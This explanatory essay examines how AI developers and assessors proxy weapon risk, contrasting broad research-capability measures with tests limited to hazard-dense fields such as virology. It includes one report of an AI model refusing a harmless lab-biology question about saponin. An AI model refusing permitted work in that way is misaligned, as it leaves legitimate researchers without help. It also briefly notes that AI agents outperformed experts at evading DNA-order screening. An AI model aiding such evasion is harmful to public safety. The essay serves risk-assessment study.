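# Measuring AI weapon risk only in hazardous scientific fields, and what this can miss

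## Why weapon risk is measured by proxy, and why broad measures raise false alarms

A weapon-risk proxy is a measurable ability of an AI model that developers and governments treat as a sign that the model could help someone make a weapon, usually a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one. The models are large general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly do scientific work. Doctors also use a proxy when they take a patient's temperature and infer an infection from a fever.

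Assessors can use either a broad or a narrow proxy for weapon risk. A broad measure covers general research capability, meaning a model's ability to do scientific research in any subject. A narrow measure covers only listed fields in which much of the expert knowledge is relevant to weapons, such as virology. The broad measure now triggers a warning for almost every strong model, so its warnings are hard to use. The narrow measure triggers fewer warnings, but it could miss a new kind of weapon that comes from an unlisted field.

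### What assessors test instead of weapons

Nobody can test weapon risk directly by giving a model to someone with bad intentions and seeing whether they build a working weapon. Even milder tests can be legally risky. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who study AI help with weapons, or merely publish their results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The findings can also be dangerous, because an attacker could learn from them which difficult steps a model can solve. Much of the data on what states do with AI is classified. Researchers therefore often study AI help with similar but harmless work, such as synthesizing a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

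The easiest tests to run are knowledge questions. *WMDP-Biology*, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses to compare models, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reverse genetics and the engineering of viral vectors. Troubleshooting tests are meant to measure the practical knowledge that people usually gain in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts on one such test in virology.

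Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it work through many steps on its own. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work. Scores on such tasks depend on how much effort the assessor allows the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, examined a task in which Anthropic had its model design RNA sequences. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so a low score may partly reflect the model's more limited resources.

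Trials with people come closest to the real question, because they measure uplift: the help a model gives beyond what a person could do with existing tools. (A recipe app gives a home cook uplift only insofar as dinner turns out better than it would have with the cookbook already on the shelf.) Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They express uplift as a ratio,

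$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the AI}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

so that a value of 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people without the AI achieve nothing at all and people with it succeed, the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning in its own right: someone who posed no threat has become one.

The results so far are mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe one trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. The earlier trials they describe found small effects or none, but had few participants and used models that soon went out of date. Most trials also involve no laboratory work. In a small trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, but nobody tried the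 plans in a laboratory, so the trial could not measure manual skill or access to materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial that did include laboratory work, but it had too few participants to yield a statistically significant result.

A trial's result also depends on which "existing tools" it compares the model with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses internet search, open literature and community forums. OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The same model could show large uplift over 2021 tools and none over Kimi K3, and both results would be correct.

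Even a well-run trial doesn't directly measure the ability to build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a harmless task as a stand-in if it predicts performance on similar tasks reasonably well, for instance by accounting for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That threshold seems low, and nobody can check whether even the most similar harmless task predicts performance on the weapon itself.

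### Thresholds and alarms

A test score can serve as a warning only after someone decides what level is worrying. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve company safety policies that the evaluation organization METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain such thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the logic as "if-then" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), meaning that if a model reaches the level, further assessment and protection follow.

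Any alarm of this sort can fail in two ways, and a few standard terms describe how well it works. The example here is a household smoke alarm.

| Term | For AI models | For a smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The proxy fires for a model that would not give serious help with a weapon | It sounds over burnt toast |
| Missed threat | The proxy stays silent for a model that would give such help | A wire smolders inside the wall and nothing sounds |
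| Base rate | The share of assessed models that really would give serious help | The share of homes that have a fire in a given year |
| Sensitivity | The share of real threats for which the proxy fires | It sounds in nine fires out of ten: 90% |
| Precision | The share of alarms that are real threats | It sounds twenty times, once for a fire: 5% |

A test that always raises an alarm misses no threats, but people soon stop heeding it. When real threats are rare, even a fairly good test raises mostly false alarms. The share that are false depends heavily on the base rate of real threats, which nobody knows for AI models. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently components have failed, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of risk from advanced AI tend to be qualitative or to rest on expert opinion.

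Most people in the field prefer false alarms to missed threats. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, and they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. Developers have been cautious too. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because, although tests had not shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, the company could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 Thinking. This is a sensible way to treat an occasional doubtful case, but it becomes a burden if the proxy raises doubts about every new model.

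### What an alarm sets off, and who pays

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an Anthropic post from August 2026, announced that an update had cut these diversions by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The alternative to launching with the filter would have been to withhold the model from everyone, including people with no interest in biology, for weeks or months.

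Anthropic calls a diverted harmless question a "false positive", which is a mistake about one request. In the table, "false alarm" means a mistake about a whole model. Anthropic thought the alarm over Fable 5 was correct because its assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. A false alarm would burden the same biologists just as much without preventing any harm.

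Two of those biologists, Constantinides and Quick, documented an example of this burden in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). They asked AI models a question about saponin, a soap-like compound that laboratories use to break open human cells in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered. Quick, who works on such methods, graded the best answers from two of them above the older Opus 5's answer, and one of those two answers cost five cents. The test used a single question and a single grader, so it is little evidence of how often refusals happen, but it shows that an honest user lost time to a safeguard while the information stayed available elsewhere.

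Developers try to soften this with trusted access programs, which give vetted users the full capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run one, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Vetting presumably suits a large pharmaceutical company better than a student or a small laboratory. Restrictions also harm people who never use the model, because the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon is also needed to make the vaccine or antidote.

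### Why a broad measure fires for every leading model

Despite these drawbacks, evaluators may use a measure as wide as general research capability because nobody can write exam questions about a weapon that does not exist yet. Inventing one requires research, which involves choosing a promising problem, designing experiments, interpreting the results and changing course when an idea fails. In its September 2026 system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If so, measuring a model's research ability is the natural way to gauge the risk, and it doesn't require a list of fields.

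Broad measures raise false alarms because the models have become so good. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests what it calls experimental research taste, the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate, fixed model wrote and ran all the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The models were compared with the best attempt on each problem from a pool of 24 human experts.

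Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it could match the experts' results with less than half the computing time. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' score has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, up from every fourteen months before. At that pace, a model at a quarter of expert level would reach expert level in about six months, so a threshold near expert level would soon cover trailing models as well as leading ones.

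Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component, which a new weapon would arguably need. But they found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the result may reflect the tasks more than the models. A more serious limitation is that all eight problems came from AI research and gave quick, clear feedback, which laboratory chemistry often does not.

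Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) provides evidence from several fields. Both names refer to the same underlying model, which Anthropic offers to the public with strong safeguards as Fable and to vetted organizations as Mythos. Before its release, the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that it also correctly predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. All of these results would count toward a broad score, although only the work on viruses has an obvious connection to weapons.

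Whether these alarms are false depends on the weapon. For known chemical and biological weapons, the alarm looks justified, because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make one. The main reason for measuring broadly, however, is the risk of novel weapons, and Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make those. Fable 5.1, the public version, had scored above the human baseline in *TasteVal*, though with a wide margin of error, so by Anthropic's own judgment a broad measure would have given a false alarm about novel weapons. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably fell short, but criticized the conclusion for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons.

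Raising the threshold until only the best model reached it would again distinguish between models, but only by research skill. It would not show which models are dangerous, because nobody has good evidence of how much research skill it takes to develop a new weapon.

### Hazard-dense fields

The narrow alternative is to test only in hazard-dense fields, where a large share of expert knowledge or tasks bears directly on making a weapon. Virology, for example, includes the study of what makes viruses infectious and deadly. Toxicology is the study of how substances poison living things and at what dose. Energetic materials chemistry is the study of explosives and propellants, which release a great deal of energy very fast. A high score in any of these fields is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to weapons than a high score on questions about black holes.

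Hazardous knowledge is denser in some fields than in others, but even the densest field is full of harmless work. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic cites this as a case where medical research needed the dangerous substance first. An assessor therefore has to choose in advance which fields to test, largely by judging how severe and how credible the harm is. The chosen fields are called listed fields, and all others are unlisted.

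### Novel agents and novel weapon classes

How much this line can miss depends on what "novel weapon" means. A novel agent is a new member of a known kind, such as a new virus or nerve gas. A novel weapon class is a kind of weapon with no precedent.

Company policies tend not to distinguish a new class of weapon from a new weapon within a known class. OpenAI's general definition of its highest threshold, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, refers to a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", which sounds like a new class. But the example in the biological and chemical version of that threshold is comparable to a new agent in the US health authorities' most dangerous category, which would be one more pathogen. Meta's policy likewise refers to a novel biological agent, and Microsoft's to novel threats within the four familiar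 categories.

A model that can design a new nerve gas has to be good at chemistry and toxicology, so narrow tests in those fields have a fair chance of catching it. They are less certain to catch a model that can invent a new class of weapon, which may depend on a science not listed as hazardous. A list drawn up in 1930 would surely have included toxicology and the chemistry of explosives, but probably not nuclear physics.

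## The case for measuring only hazard-dense fields

People who favor narrow measurement mostly accept that a list of hazardous fields can miss something. They argue that assessors have limited time, and that a developer can act on a warning only if it shows what to protect. A developer can use a high score for making viruses more contagious to decide which questions to block and which customers to vet, but a high score for general research capability shows only that the model is good at science.

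OpenAI faced a similar situation in the summer of 2026, though with hacking instead of weapons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work involving Astra or other cyber models, and extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that a monitored model uses, so it helps to know which models need it most. OpenAI also took a less targeted step, pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident.

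### Testing abilities, with pandemics first

The most developed argument for measuring only hazardous fields comes from biology. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) write mainly about models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. They start from the premise that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, and that the serious danger lies in a few areas. Biologists have spent decades working out which laboratory experiments belong to those areas, and Pannu and colleagues want AI assessors to build on that work.

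Pannu and colleagues do not want assessors to copy the official lists of dangerous pathogens. Biotechnologists can now use parts of one organism to give another new traits, so a dangerous virus need not match any name on a list. Lists can also make people feel safer than they are, and so less watchful for new techniques. Pannu and colleagues agree with a 2006 panel of the US National Academies that it is futile to predict exactly how attackers will misuse biology. They would keep the lists for controlling access to whole organisms, because an export inspector can tell from an organism's name whether it is forbidden.

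For AI models, they would test abilities, such as whether a model can help make a pathogen spread more easily, whichever pathogen it is. Their examples follow the kinds of research that US policy singled out for review in 2024. When they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of these abilities in AI models, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Researchers had also explored the design of more toxic molecules, but only on computers.

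Pannu and colleagues would begin with abilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. Although a toxin can kill many people, it doesn't spread between them as a contagious virus does. Such a virus can overwhelm hospitals and force governments into harsh containment measures. They admit that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similarly high bar for novel chemical and biological weapons, requiring the potential for consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

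Restricting scientific information is hard, both practically and legally, so Pannu and colleagues want assessors "to use a scalpel rather than an ax", concentrating on the few most dangerous abilities and letting other research proceed. They also point out that if most biological models turned out to lack these abilities, biosecurity experts would know they could worry less about those models. A broad measure that flags every leading model cannot identify the ones that warrant less worry.

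This only partly supports a measure based on fields. Pannu and colleagues narrow by consequence and reject narrowing by the name of the organism, and some of their objections to lists of organisms also apply to lists of fields. An assessor who has tested virology, toxicology and explosives may feel as falsely secure as one who has checked every pathogen on a government list. Their ranking also fits poorly with the usual choice of hazard-dense fields, which includes explosives, because explosives don't spread. Because they write only about biology, their method doesn't help an assessor decide whether to look at physics.

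### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, covers more than biology. OpenAI pays the closest attention to abilities in what it calls tracked categories. It measures these abilities before it deploys a major new model, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. An ability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's policy. The right-hand column gives an example of what each criterion would exclude.

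| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What this would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the AI's ability to the severe harm | A weapon that nobody has imagined yet |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build a test that closely tracks the potential for harm | Nuclear weapons work that outsiders cannot study because it is classified |
| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | A pipe bomb |
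| Net new | Nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Instructions that a search engine could already find in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from unfolding | Slow pollution of a river that the authorities could notice and clean up |

Three areas met the criteria in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the criteria remain an unusually clear public statement of why a developer would watch some dangers more closely than others.

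The "plausible" criterion matters most for novel weapon classes, because it excludes weapons that nobody has thought of, before anyone considers how to measure them. The "net new" criterion excludes less than it seems to, because the baseline is fixed at 2021.

Together, the criteria can exclude a field full of hazardous knowledge. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's policy does not call for tests of a model's ability to help develop high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons. Explosives are probably excluded because they don't meet the criteria for severity and novelty. The truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 was made largely of fertilizer. The death toll was far below OpenAI's threshold, and the bombers needed no AI. An assessor who chose fields by hazard density would almost certainly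 include the chemistry of explosives, which OpenAI's criteria might leave out.

The "measurable" criterion has drawn the most pointed objection. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 standards taken from riskier industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They suggest that the criterion may be too strict, because a risk can be important even if there is no good test for it. If OpenAI cannot measure something rigorously, they want it to explain why a rougher measure would not help. Cohere, another company they scored, rules out radiological and nuclear risks partly because the research methods in that area are immature. This is a reason to improve the methods, but only weak evidence that the danger is small.

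Supporters can reply that a risk nobody can measure cannot trigger a rule. Without a test, a developer with an "if-then" policy cannot tell whether the "if" condition has been met. The rule would then apply to every model, to none, or only to those that worried someone senior. OpenAI also addresses risks it cannot measure. It keeps nuclear and radiological risks on a second list for further research, and it builds safeguards to stop its models from helping people build such weapons.

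This reply works for automatic rules, but not for deciding what deserves attention. A rough test might be too weak to justify withholding a model but good enough to justify a week of expert scrutiny. Whether a risk is measurable also depends on who is measuring it. OpenAI said it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it planned to consult US national security officials. A government laboratory with cleared staff can do that work. The criterion would be easier to defend if it required that somebody, not necessarily the developer, could measure the risk.

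OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows a different weakness. The company decided that the risk of AI manipulating people did not fit its criteria, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns that risk to other policies, such as restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning. Stelling and colleagues criticize OpenAI for never explaining which criterion persuasion fails, but they still rated it one of only three companies that gave more than a minimal justification for what they left out.

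### Testing the field that could speed up the others

Anthropic limits the fields it covers on different grounds. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, has a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The policy's examples of these fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

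For now, Anthropic tests only AI research. It reasons that this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, and that ability in it is easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could, on its own, make all the other threats develop very quickly. A model that is good at AI research can help build a better model, which may then be good at designing weapons. Testing AI research can therefore give early warning of several threats.

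Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Faster progress from more staff or computing power would not count.

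"Double the rate" means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. AI progress compounds, so this is a bigger jump than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{One ordinary year:}\quad & 3 \times 3 = 9 \\
\text{One year at double the rate:}\quad & 9 \times 9 = 81
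\end{aligned}
$$

Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because other things, such as computing power, also limit progress. Some readers thought the threshold referred to productivity, so Anthropic reworded it in April 2026.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

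METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic measures one field, but the result is a warning about every field. As a proxy for weapon risk, the test doesn't show which fields are becoming dangerous, and this is also the main drawback of the broad measure. Anthropic's planned response at this threshold includes tighter security and comprehensive logs of its AI development, neither of which depends on whether the danger is a new pathogen or a new explosive.

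The test of AI research could also miss a model that is only moderately useful in that field but very useful to someone making a weapon. Anthropic's separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons cover part of that gap. The test is best understood as a way to gain time, and it works only if people use that time to develop tests in the other fields.

### Choosing fields by hazard density

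Neither company chooses fields by estimating how much of their content is hazardous. An assessor who wanted to do so could proceed like this:

1. Decide how much harm counts, for instance OpenAI's thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Without a minimum, almost any field qualifies, since people can hurt each other with kitchen chemicals.
2. Take the candidate fields from a classification that somebody made for another purpose, such as the subject headings of a research library. Otherwise the assessor will only consider fields that already have a bad reputation.
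3. Draw a random sample of tasks from each field, using exam questions, laboratory procedures and problems from recent papers.
4. Ask weapons specialists to judge each task. They have to decide whether someone who could do it would get past a step that normally stops an attacker. At least two specialists should judge each task independently, because they will often disagree.
5. Calculate the share of hazardous tasks in each field, with a margin of error.
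6. Rank the fields by that share and by how bad the worst outcome would be. Then choose a cutoff and a date for doing it all again.

The calculation in the fifth step is simple. If the specialists mark $k$ of $n$ tasks as hazardous, the estimated density $d$ and its approximate 95% margin of error are

$$d = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the specialists mark 60 of 200 virology tasks and 4 of 200 astronomy tasks. Virology then has a density of 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points, and astronomy has 2%, give or take about 2. A difference that large would remain even if the specialists disagreed about many tasks. The difference between toxicology and pharmacology would probably be much smaller, so disagreement would matter more. Specialists could disagree, for example, about whether the snake-venom research behind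 captopril is hazardous.

The result also depends on how the assessor divides science into fields. Suppose that virology makes up a twentieth of biology, and that the rest of biology contains nothing hazardous. Biology as a whole would then have a density of 1.5%, which is lower than astronomy's, and the assessor would leave all of it, including virology, off the list. Comparing fields of similar size would reduce the problem. Listing single abilities, as Pannu and colleagues do, would also reduce it, because there would be less room to argue about boundaries.

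A field where one task in ten thousand is hazardous may also be more dangerous than a field where a thousand are, if that one task is the step that has always stopped attackers. This is why the sixth step includes the worst outcome. But the assessor can only guess how severe that outcome would be, so weighing it against the share of hazardous tasks, which she can count, makes the ranking a matter of judgment again.

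The specialists can recognize a step toward a weapon only if they know of that kind of weapon, a deeper problem that more specialists and larger samples would not fix. They would do reasonably well with new agents, but they would probably mark as harmless a task that later proved crucial to a new class of weapon.

Secrecy would make the estimates hard to check. A list of the tasks that most help attackers would itself be useful to them, and some companies already keep their biosecurity tests private for that reason. Pannu and colleagues suggest that policymakers set up secure channels for developers to share such tests with each other and with governments. Outside researchers would still have to take the density figures largely on trust.

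Even a rough count would improve on how companies now choose what to monitor. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, and most of them do not explain why they chose some risks and left out others. Published densities, even for whole fields and without the underlying tasks, would at least let critics ask why a company tests one field and ignores another with a similar density.

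### Which fields have tests

Listing a field is of little use until someone can test models in it, and current tests are concentrated in biology. Virology has the most, including the knowledge questions, laboratory troubleshooting and DNA design tasks described earlier. Even in virology, coverage depends on the kind of model. A model trained on genetic sequences cannot answer written questions, so it needs computational tasks. For Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, assessors adapted ProteinGym, a collection of tests for models that design proteins. Pannu and colleagues reported in 2025 that no independent group had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

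Chemistry has fewer tests than biology. WMDP, the collection of multiple-choice questions that includes *WMDP-Biology*, has 408 questions on chemistry, about a third as many as on biology. The second International AI Safety Report also notes that chemical risks have been neglected compared with biological ones. Developers have contributed to this. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as a proxy for chemistry as well. That may be a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it means that a "biological and chemical" category can be assessed mainly through biology tests.

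No widely used public test seems to focus on explosives. Safety researchers often check whether a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but this doesn't measure how good the explanation would have been. A model that always refuses could still give expert help to anyone who found a way around the refusals. Measuring ability would require questions on the synthesis, stability and performance of energetic materials, along with chemists to grade the answers. Many of those chemists presumably work for armed forces or mining companies, which AI developers have had less reason to consult than university biology departments.

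A developer that adopted narrow measurement today would in practice test mostly virology and some chemistry. A rule like OpenAI's could keep things that way, because a field without a test looks unmeasurable and stays off the list, which leaves developers little reason to pay for a test. Governments are better placed to change this, because they employ weapons specialists and can commission a test before any company's policy requires one.

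## The case for keeping the measure broad

New tests would help only in fields that somebody had already thought to list. The case for a broad measure rests on the other fields, and it predates today's AI models. In the mid-2000s, the virologist Stanley Lemon and the microbiologist David Relman chaired a US committee on the biological weapons that might appear over the next five to ten years. The committee knew that readers might hope for a list of future threats, but its report, the National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), does not contain one because the committee expected any such list to be out of date within months.

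### Why the National Academies panel distrusted lists

The United States already had a list of "select agents", the viruses, bacteria and toxins that laboratories may handle only under special security rules. The panel thought the list had serious gaps. It left out some bacteria that state weapons programs had used, the many biologically active molecules that drug researchers discover each year, and any organism that biologists might one day build from scratch. Some experts were particularly worried about bioregulators, small molecules that can disrupt the immune, nervous and hormone systems and that an attacker could use without any germ.

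The panel doubted that anyone could keep such a list complete. RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes, became prominent while the panel was still working. Few people had foreseen PCR, the method of copying DNA that biologists now use widely. Forecasts can also overestimate a danger. The National Academies report repeats a US intelligence prediction that a major biological terrorist attack would probably happen by 2020, but none occurred.

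The panel's most useful point for AI assessors is that a new approach to a problem typically comes from an unrelated field. Biologists, for example, borrowed techniques from computer chip manufacturing to make DNA microarrays, which hold huge numbers of short DNA strands on a small surface. An assessor who tested only biology would have had no reason to look at chip manufacturing. The panel also warned that a list may give people "an unwarranted sense of security because of what is not on it", a worry that Pannu and colleagues later shared.

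The panel did not want to abolish lists. It accepted that anyone with limited resources has to set priorities, which requires a list of some kind, and it suggested keeping several for different purposes. It also sorted new technologies into four groups by what they do:

- finding new molecules or organisms
- designing them to order
- understanding and manipulating living systems
- producing, packaging and delivering biological material

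This is still a list, but a technology can fit into one of the groups before anyone has thought of a weapon that uses it.

The panel wanted wider monitoring without wider restrictions. It thought that most biological research would probably be of little interest to weapon makers, and that restricting the flow of scientific information would leave society less able to defend itself. It would probably have disliked a broad measure that led developers to block ordinary biology questions. Its report gives good reason to look beyond the listed fields, but little reason to treat general scientific skill as a warning sign.

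### Can a list cover what nobody has imagined?

Applied to AI models, the argument against lists runs as follows:

1. A list can contain only dangers that somebody has imagined.
2. A novel weapon class is by definition not among them.
3. So when a model raises no alarm in the listed fields, the assessor has learned nothing about whether it could help invent such a weapon.

Narrow measurement uses a list of fields, so it can cover weapons that nobody has imagined yet. Listing chemistry, for example, covers at least roughly every weapon that chemists might one day make. But assessors choose the fields by thinking about weapons they already know, so they may leave out a field whose weapons they have not imagined.

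The second claim is weaker than it looks, because a weapon class with no precedent may still have been imagined and may still come from a listed field. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could make mass destruction affordable, gives the example of mirror life, a bacterium built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. Nobody has made one, and it would be unlike any existing weapon. But in 2024 scientists publicly warned against making mirror bacteria, and the skills required belong to biology and chemistry, which assessors already test. How much this weakens the argument depends on how often new weapon classes come from unlisted fields, which is a historical question.

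The third claim is too strong. Let a "threat" here mean a model that could help invent a weapon from an unlisted field, and "silence" mean that the tests in the listed fields raise no alarm. Then

$$\text{odds of a threat after silence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{threat})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{no threat})}$$

The assessor learns nothing from a pass only if dangerous models pass the field tests exactly as often as harmless ones. That seems unlikely, because a model that could invent a weapon from new physics would probably be good at chemistry too, and so more likely to fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30% of dangerous models would pass, compared with 60% of harmless ones. A pass would then halve the odds that a model is dangerous, for instance from 1:100 to 1:200. That is some reassurance, but not enough to call the model safe.

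A more modest argument still holds. Passing tests in the listed fields is only weak evidence that a model is safe in the unlisted ones, so a developer should not treat a good result in virology as clearance for everything else. This doesn't show that a broad measure would do better, because a broad measure also has to test something specific. *TasteVal*, for instance, covers only AI research, so using it to warn of an unknown weapon means assuming that skill at AI experiments carries over to whatever science the weapon requires.

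### What "novel" means in company policies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest weapons thresholds are too narrow to cover unforeseen weapons in general, although both use the word "novel".

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs. A model crosses the threshold if it would let this team design and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would have needed if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

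Defining help as standing in for a specialist is sensible for a novel agent, because the specialists exist and an assessor can ask them how the model compares. It would not work for a novel weapon class, because a kind of weapon with no precedent has no specialists whom the model could stand in for or who could grade its answers.

OpenAI applies its highest level, Critical, only within its three tracked categories, though the level sounds broader. In the biological and chemical category, it covers a model that can help with a new top-category pathogen, or one that can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. The cybersecurity threshold also uses "novel" to describe new strategies for attacking well-defended targets. OpenAI considers novel cyberattacks the most serious kind because they are unpredictable and scarce.

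OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The harm still has to fit one of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The examples for the framework's highest weapons tier include the "discovery of novel agents" but not of novel classes.

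OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The first danger that OpenAI rated as qualitatively new thus arose in a field it was already watching. Supporters of narrow measurement could count this as a success, but OpenAI could hardly have found such a danger in a field it did not test.

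### Writers who expect unforeseen weapons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known reason to expect an unforeseen, catastrophic technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) and some are gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless societies first become far better at preventing it.

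His main evidence is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons, which he and Matthew van der Merwe retell in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. They conclude that humanity was lucky because building a bomb turned out to require rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have built one with glass, metal and an electric current, societies could not easily have banned such common materials, and the knowledge would have been very hard to erase.

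The story supports a broad measure because nobody can see the color of a ball before drawing it. An assessor who watches only the fields that have produced dangerous balls before assumes that the next one will come from the same part of the urn. But the story shows only that a black ball is possible. Nobody knows whether the urn contains any, or how many, and the lack of one so far could mean either that the urn is safe or that we have been lucky. The remedies Bostrom considers, much stronger preventive policing and global governance, are also quite different from testing AI models.

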